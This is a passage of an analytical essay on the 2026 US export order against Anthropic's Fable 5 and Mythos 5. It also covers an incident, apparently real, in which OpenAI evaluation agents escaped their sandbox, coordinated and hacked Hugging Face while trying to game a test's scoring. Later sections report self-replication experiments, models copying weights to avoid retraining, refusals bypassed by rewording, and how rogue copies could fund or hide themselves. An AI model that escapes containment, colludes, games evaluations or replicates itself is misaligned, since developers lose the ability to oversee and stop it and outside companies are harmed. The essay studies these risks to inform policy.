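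The Trump administration adopted a policy of not enforcing the rule, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. There was therefore little chance to observe the rule's effects.

### From the order to the withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

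At 5:21 that Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

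Lutnick justified the order by citing an unacceptable risk that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The letter gave no details. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had described their evidence only verbally, and that the evidence seemed to concern a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards.

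Amazon researchers had found the bypass. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write exploit code for one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could also write the exploit code. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

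David Sacks, who had recently left his post as White House AI adviser, made a better case for the order. Tsai (2026), in *Export Control for Fable and Mythos*, quotes him as arguing that Fable is Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails fail, the public has Mythos. On this view, the concern was what the next bypass might expose, even if the first exposed very little.

Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it shut out Americans too.

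On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Fortune (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained under the full restriction.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on how it releases models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back.

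### Why remote access was a new kind of export

Sending a controlled file abroad is an export under American law. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Anthropic's customers received only access over a network, not the weights or the code.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long treated this kind of access as outside its rules. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau concluded that using software over a network is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. All three were still on the BIS website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests its supporters thought BIS didn't already have that power.

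Mayer Brown found two other ways the order was new. Lutnick treated the model itself as controlled technology, whereas the Diffusion Rule had covered only weights. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick didn't identify that item. He also relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, but applied the restriction to all foreigners worldwide. Mayer Brown accepted, however, that the models' reported capabilities gave the government factual grounds to worry about foreign intelligence agencies.

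Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process that the law requires for controls on emerging technologies. Their letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026), also asked whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same abilities.

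Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and didn't need to. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that a letter telling one company it needs a licence doesn't go through the same process as a licence application. Even if he is right, the law on emerging technologies may still have required public notice.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. It sued the government on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's legal powers. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the court never ruled on whether remote access can be an export. Spencer Fane was Legion's law firm, which may partly explain why its account is so critical of the government.

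### Did the order repeat the encryption controls?

On 19 June, a week into the shutdown, TechCrunch argued that the government was repeating its failed attempt to control encryption. R Street, a free-market think tank, argued in *Model Panic* that restricting one company's model doesn't control a capability if people can get that capability elsewhere. This related argument doesn't rely on the history of encryption.

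PGP is a poor precedent for enforcing the order. By the time customs officers opened their investigation, PGP was on computers around the world, and nobody could remove it. Fable 5 ran only on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled, so Anthropic could cut off every user on the evening the letter arrived.

The web browsers of the 1990s are a closer match, because there too a rule about foreigners restrained large companies and left their American customers worse off. The browser makers obeyed the encryption rules, and many Americans got the weak export version. Anthropic also obeyed, and Americans lost Fable 5 because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreigners. The government wanted to restrict Americans too in the 1990s, but probably not in 2026, since Lutnick's first exemptions went to American organisations.

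R Street's argument about substitutes is stronger, though it overstates how good they were in June. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with weights that anyone could download, and R Street puts it within one percentage point of the leading American models. But government testers at CAISI found its hacking ability similar to Claude Opus 4.6's, and Opus 4.6 is a much weaker model than Mythos 5.

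R Street also reports that two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got results comparable to those of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview with older open models. The firms ran these models on software in which Mythos had already found flaws, so they knew there was something to find. An attacker usually wouldn't know that about the software they were examining.

Better substitutes arrived within months. In September an American developer reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, according to a report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China. If Lutnick had left the order in force, abilities like those of Mythos Preview might have stayed scarce until late summer. Mythos 5 was newer, so its best abilities might have stayed scarce longer.

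The order on Fable 5 resembles the encryption controls when foreign products existed but the best American ones were still ahead. By 1999, foreign encryption products were about as good as American ones.

### What the shutdown achieved

Anthropic was able to carry out the order quickly, but that doesn't mean the order did more good than harm. For 18 days nobody, including foreign intelligence agencies, could use Fable 5 through Anthropic or its partners. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model before the order.

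The order would also have been hard to enforce against foreigners alone. A foreign spy can claim to be American, use a stolen identity or pay an American to open an account. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) notes that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to query Claude. If Anthropic had tried to exclude only foreigners, it would probably have inconvenienced honest ones while missing many of the people the government was worried about.

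Lutnick's list of approved organisations avoided this problem for Mythos 5. Anthropic was already choosing its Mythos customers, and a developer can check a hundred companies and agencies, though not every user of a product meant for the general public.

The new classifier dealt with Amazon's technique with less disruption than the shutdown did, because it acts on requests regardless of who makes them. Sacks's worry about future bypasses is still valid, since Anthropic doubts that any model's safeguards can be perfect. But that is a reason to take a model offline for everyone, including Americans, while its developer repairs a serious fault.

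Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss of the models weakened allied countries' cyber defences. The loss also embarrassed the United States abroad. Some European lawmakers called the government's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own models. R Street thinks such episodes push customers towards Chinese models, which is plausible, but it gives no figures for how many switched.

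The shutdown may have had a benefit that Lutnick didn't mention. American agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable 5's answers. If it did, the order roughly halved the five weeks Moonshot had to collect them, though Moonshot evidently still collected enough to train the model.

The order may have more influence as a threat. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate with the government before releasing a model. This cooperation is officially voluntary under an executive order Trump signed ten days before Lutnick's letter. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for bringing the controls back and gave companies no right to a hearing or an appeal. The Ninth Circuit objected to the encryption rules for similar reasons.

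### Later moves against open weights

The government soon faced a model it couldn't switch off, Moonshot's Kimi K3. On 22 July, days before Moonshot published the weights, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against companies that steal American technology through distillation. He also threatened to put them on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply with certain goods or technology.

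Neither measure would do much to restrict the weights themselves. Stout explains that the Entity List restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it, and that the export rules mostly don't cover freely published software. Z.ai was already on the Entity List when it published GLM-5.3. The president's emergency economic powers don't extend to "informational materials", and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

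*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not banned Chinese open models or put their developers on the Entity List over distillation. The government relied more on restricting what its own bodies could buy, while American developers worked on technical defences.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate for such a chokepoint because nobody can copy them for free. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a 132-page rule to stop Chinese companies from getting round the chip controls by using data centres in other countries. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*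 that the rule also requires new licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

The department says it aims to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models. If this works, their next open models may come later or be weaker, but it will not affect the models they have already published.

In their report, dated four days after the chip rule, the House committees compare Chinese models with telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress set aside $5 billion to remove from American networks. Models are harder to find than radios on a mast. A company may not know it has a Chinese model, because someone can download the model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. The committees therefore recommend finding out which models organisations are running, as well as building American alternatives.

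China has meanwhile considered restricting its own models. In July officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover running a model on computers abroad if it contains restricted technology, but not using one through a website, an app or an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing.

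As BIS did before June, the proposal distinguishes between transferring a technology and letting people use it remotely. It also lets officials act before a developer publishes the weights, while a refusal can still keep them private. So far officials have used this power lightly. Exporters have had to register some transfers since 16 October, and within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November.

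The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is strong evidence against the claim that legal limits on distribution fail, at least when a company runs the model on computers it controls. It did much less to control the underlying abilities, because Chinese developers could build and publish their own models with those abilities. The order also shows that a wanted file doesn't spread widely if no outsider can get a first copy. It doesn't test whether a file that has spread can be recalled, because Anthropic withdrew a service rather than a file. No outsider is known to have had the weights, so the order also doesn't test whether further copies cost almost nothing once an outsider has one, whether anyone who holds a copy can use it, or whether a copy does nothing until a person uses it.

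## The Hugging Face intrusion: models that act without an operator

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening because it controlled the computers that ran the model. OpenAI's models were also running on the company's own computers when they broke into Hugging Face, the site where many developers publish open weights, in July 2026. Nobody had told them to attack another company, and OpenAI took nine days to discover the intrusion. Unlike the cases of pirated songs, Unix and PGP, the intrusion lets us test the claim that a copy does nothing until a person uses it.

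### What OpenAI's models did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software, using a test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, a model has to attack a program through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden piece of text as proof. OpenAI wanted to see the models' full ability, so it ran them without many of the safeguards in its customers' versions. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

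By 8 July some agents had reached the internet anyway. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system, but Hugging Face couldn't tell whose it was. The company found no tampering with the public models on its site. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI noticed odd activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and announced this on 21 July.

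Most of the activity came from a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it. Some of the activity also came from GPT-5.6 Sol itself, running with reduced safeguards.

OpenAI let three researchers from the evaluation group METR and the safety laboratory Redwood Research spend six days on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of assignments while it was active. Some agents refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 that were exchanging messages at the time soon joined.

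The two investigations give different motives. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models were looking for the test's solutions. METR found that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Many of the tasks the agents discussed seemed impossible, and the agents had already worked out the hidden text by cheating. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the scoring program to check how they got the text, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about that program. OpenAI's version made no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

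A person had started every run and set every task, but no person chose Hugging Face as a target. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that this was the highest level of autonomy anyone had seen from a language model in a hacking operation.

However, the conditions were unusual. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models can be over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym when they run with ChatGPT's standard software and instructions. METR's account is also limited because its researchers had too many transcripts to read and relied on AI agents that were often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands or results that the agents had faked.

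### What left OpenAI, and what kept running

OpenAI doesn't report that any weights left its systems, but it doesn't expressly rule this out, and METR did not examine how far the security breach went. A theft seems unlikely, because the agents were trying to fool a scoring program, and a copy of their weights on another computer wouldn't have helped. OpenAI locked down the weights of the research model and related models by 23 July, then found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

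Some of what the agents set up outlasted the runs that created it. On Hugging Face's servers, they installed a program that kept checking for new commands, and Hugging Face had to remove it and rebuild the machines. On OpenAI's network, staff deleted 22 administrator accounts and stopped six groups of programs. Agents running on a different model had meanwhile found keys and code left over from the earlier attack and used them to regain control of part of OpenAI's network. An attack can continue after the agents that began it have stopped, if they leave behind material that other agents can use.

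Neither company reports finding a running copy of a model among these leftovers. The models depended on OpenAI's computers throughout. When many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, the attack on Hugging Face slowed sharply.

OpenAI could have stopped the models at any time, but it didn't realise it needed to. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert traced it to an ExploitGym run and decided to let the run continue.

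### Four kinds of independence

People who call a model "autonomous" or "rogue" may mean any of four things:

- It acts without step-by-step instructions.
- It starts more instances of itself on hardware it can already use.
- It copies its own weights to a computer elsewhere.
- It sustains itself there, by getting hold of the hardware it needs and avoiding shutdown.

The Hugging Face intrusion is strong evidence only that models can act without step-by-step instructions. OpenAI had launched the agents, and the coordinating agents recruited hundreds of helpers that were already running. Starting new instances is fairly ordinary when a developer allows it, and OpenAI trains its models to launch a few helpers and divide a task among them. A model copying its weights elsewhere and continuing to run there would be far more serious, because the developer could no longer stop it by ending a run.

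Songs, Unix and PGP did none of these things. Among older files, only worms came close, since they copy themselves from computer to computer. But a worm like WannaCry can't look for a new flaw once people have fixed the one it uses.

### Testing whether models can copy themselves

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, an early test of self-replication, in 2025. It divides self-replication into tasks, such as passing the identity checks needed to open a financial account and buying computing time from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60%. Models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing a copy and keeping access to the machine. AISI thought the models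 were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory.

A model that scores 60% on separate tasks may complete the whole job less often than that. If the job took four steps in a row, and the model had an independent 60% chance at each, it would finish about 13% of the time.

Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, later tested the steps together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They told each agent to break into a particular server and install a working model there, and counted a run as successful only if the new copy answered requests. The Qwen models, whose weights are open, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B.

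| Model | What it copied | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% |

Excluding refusals greatly raises the success rate of some models. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so it succeeded in only 7% of all runs. But Air and colleagues could often get past refusals by describing the task differently, and anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

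The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a machine in Canada. It installed itself on a machine in the United States, that copy installed another in Finland, and the Finnish copy installed one in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes. They then stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working.

The targets were much easier to attack than most real ones. Each had a single simple flaw and no active defences, stored a useful password where the agent could find it, and had chips that could run the model. The researchers also told the agent which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable machines with suitable chips would probably be the main obstacle in the real world.

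The Hugging Face intrusion weakens the objection about easy targets, since OpenAI's agents broke into a real company with a security team. But those agents didn't try to install themselves anywhere, and the Qwen models didn't face serious defences. It looks possible for some models to break into a defended company and for others to install themselves on new machines, but nobody has publicly shown one model doing both.

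### Would a model try?

AISI found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Researchers have seen attempts in more contrived situations. Air and colleagues cite a study in which more than half the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a computer cluster and were under pressure to keep things running. In another study, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents stating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When it then had a chance to copy its weights out, it did so in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% for the control.

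Researchers disagree about how much of this behaviour comes from the way they write their tests. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment led by Dawn Song at Berkeley in which a model moved another model's weights to a different server. Song said the prompt hadn't mentioned protecting other models. But Google DeepMind found that models' earlier attempts to avoid shutdown came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of achieving a goal.

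The Hugging Face intrusion makes this dispute less important than it seems. OpenAI's agents did serious damage without any apparent wish to survive, because they kept trying to pass a test. A model could copy itself for a similarly ordinary reason, such as a task that would take longer than its scheduled run. A person could also tell it to. Air and colleagues point out that criminals and states already use self-spreading programs and have good reasons to build better ones.

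### What a self-running copy would need

In 2024 METR gave the name "rogue replication" to the threat of AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown, and treated it as a separate kind of danger. Such an agent would need weights, hardware it could pay for or steal, and a way to avoid shutdown.

To copy itself, a closed model would have to get its weights past the limits on outgoing data that developers such as Anthropic are building. An open model's weights are already public, and in some of Palisade's runs the agent downloaded them from Hugging Face instead of sending them from its own machine. A closed model could also install an open one to carry on its work, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with Qwen, but the substitute would be weaker.

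An agent could even copy only its instructions and supporting software, without the weights, and pay a hosting company for access to a model. This needs very little hardware, but the host can close the account.

A machine that runs Kimi K3 well rents for about $1,700 a day. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single older chip that rents for $24 to $48 a day. An agent could find even this hard to earn honestly, because it would be selling the same answers as every other host of the same model, and large hosts can charge less. Fraud and extortion would probably pay better.

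Stopping criminals from making money online is difficult, but stopping them from spending it on chips might be easier. Cloud providers could check the identity of everyone who rents a powerful machine. However, they would have to check many ordinary companies, and AISI already tests whether models can pass identity checks.

**Avoiding shutdown.** A single copy is easy to stop once found. A population of copies grows only if each one makes, on average, more than one working copy before its owner or provider shuts it down. At a success rate of 33% and up to an hour per attempt, a copy would need about three hours and three suitable targets to replace itself. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. Copies would therefore probably have enough time to replace themselves, but there may be too few vulnerable machines with the right chips.

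METR has also studied an easier version of the threat, in which agents run without permission on their developer's own computers. The weights and chips are already there, and the developer pays for the electricity. METR assessed agents at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. It found that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" of this kind, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-generated summary. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* traces the motive to developers rewarding models for solving problems by any means available, which may lead a model to take extra computing power to help with a task. OpenAI's agents behaved much like this in July, but they took over outside machines and didn't start hidden copies of themselves.

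### How strong are the objections?

The size of the best open models is a good reason to doubt that they could keep running for long without an operator. Few organisations have a machine that can run Kimi K3, and those that do would probably notice someone else using it. Moving such a large file between companies is also easy to notice. Most of the places where a copy could run undetected are data centres run by registered companies, which can switch the copy off.

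A rogue population might also fall behind, because leading laboratories would keep training better models with far more computing power. Defenders could use those models to find the copies and fix the flaws they exploit. This argument is persuasive as long as the laboratories keep going. If they wanted to slow down because their own models were becoming dangerous, the rogue copies wouldn't. The copies would also have no employees for the authorities to trace.

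The ability to copy itself doesn't make a model dangerous. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* cites a 2025 paper arguing that a model's objectives, persistence and access to tools matter far more. The Hugging Face intrusion is a good example, since the agents did all their damage without making a known copy of their weights. But copying does make a dangerous model harder to stop. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access to its servers on 13 July, and OpenAI began stopping the remaining runs six days later. Stopping those runs would have achieved much less if independent copies had been running in many other places.

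### Smaller models and stolen accounts

The argument from size gets weaker as small models improve. Qwen3.5-35B never copied itself in 25 runs, although it broke into the target in about a third of them. Its successor, with the same number of weights, copied itself in 13% of its runs. Air and colleagues say both this successor and Qwen3.6-27B can run on the best gaming cards. Far more people own such cards than data-centre chips, and their home connections get much less monitoring.

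These small models are much worse at hacking than the research model that attacked Hugging Face. The danger would be greater if an equally capable model could run on one or two chips. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to become comparably capable soon, but doesn't say how large they will be. If the trends described by Epoch AI continue, smaller models will match them some time later.

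An agent using stolen computing accounts would not need an income, because the accounts' owners would pay. It would also be harder to spot, since its work would appear under a real customer's name. During the intrusion, OpenAI's agents used other people's accounts on four services, including one to relay traffic and another to store data. They had found the login details exposed on the internet.

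How long a stolen account lasts depends partly on the size of the model running on it. Most customers would be alarmed by an extra $1,700 a day for Kimi K3 as soon as they saw the bill, but a large company might not notice an extra $40 a day for months. Stolen accounts are therefore most useful for running small models, and a provider looking only for unusually large customers would miss these models. Providers could instead look for unexpected model software and large transfers between unrelated customers, but both are common at companies that work with AI.

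The intrusion and the Palisade experiments are evidence against the claim that a copy does nothing until a person uses it. The claim is still true of a file on a disk, and OpenAI's staff started every agent that attacked Hugging Face. But no person chose the target, and in Palisade's chain no person started the copies in the United States, Finland or India. The chain also supports the claim that once an outsider has a copy, more copies cost almost nothing, if somebody else's chips are available to run them. It also supports the claim that whoever holds a copy can use it, but the evidence covers only small models. The intrusion doesn't test whether anyone can recall a file that has spread, because no weights are known to have left OpenAI. Neither case tests whether legal limits on distribution fail or whether a wanted file spreads widely, though a model that copied itself could spread even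 if nobody wanted it.
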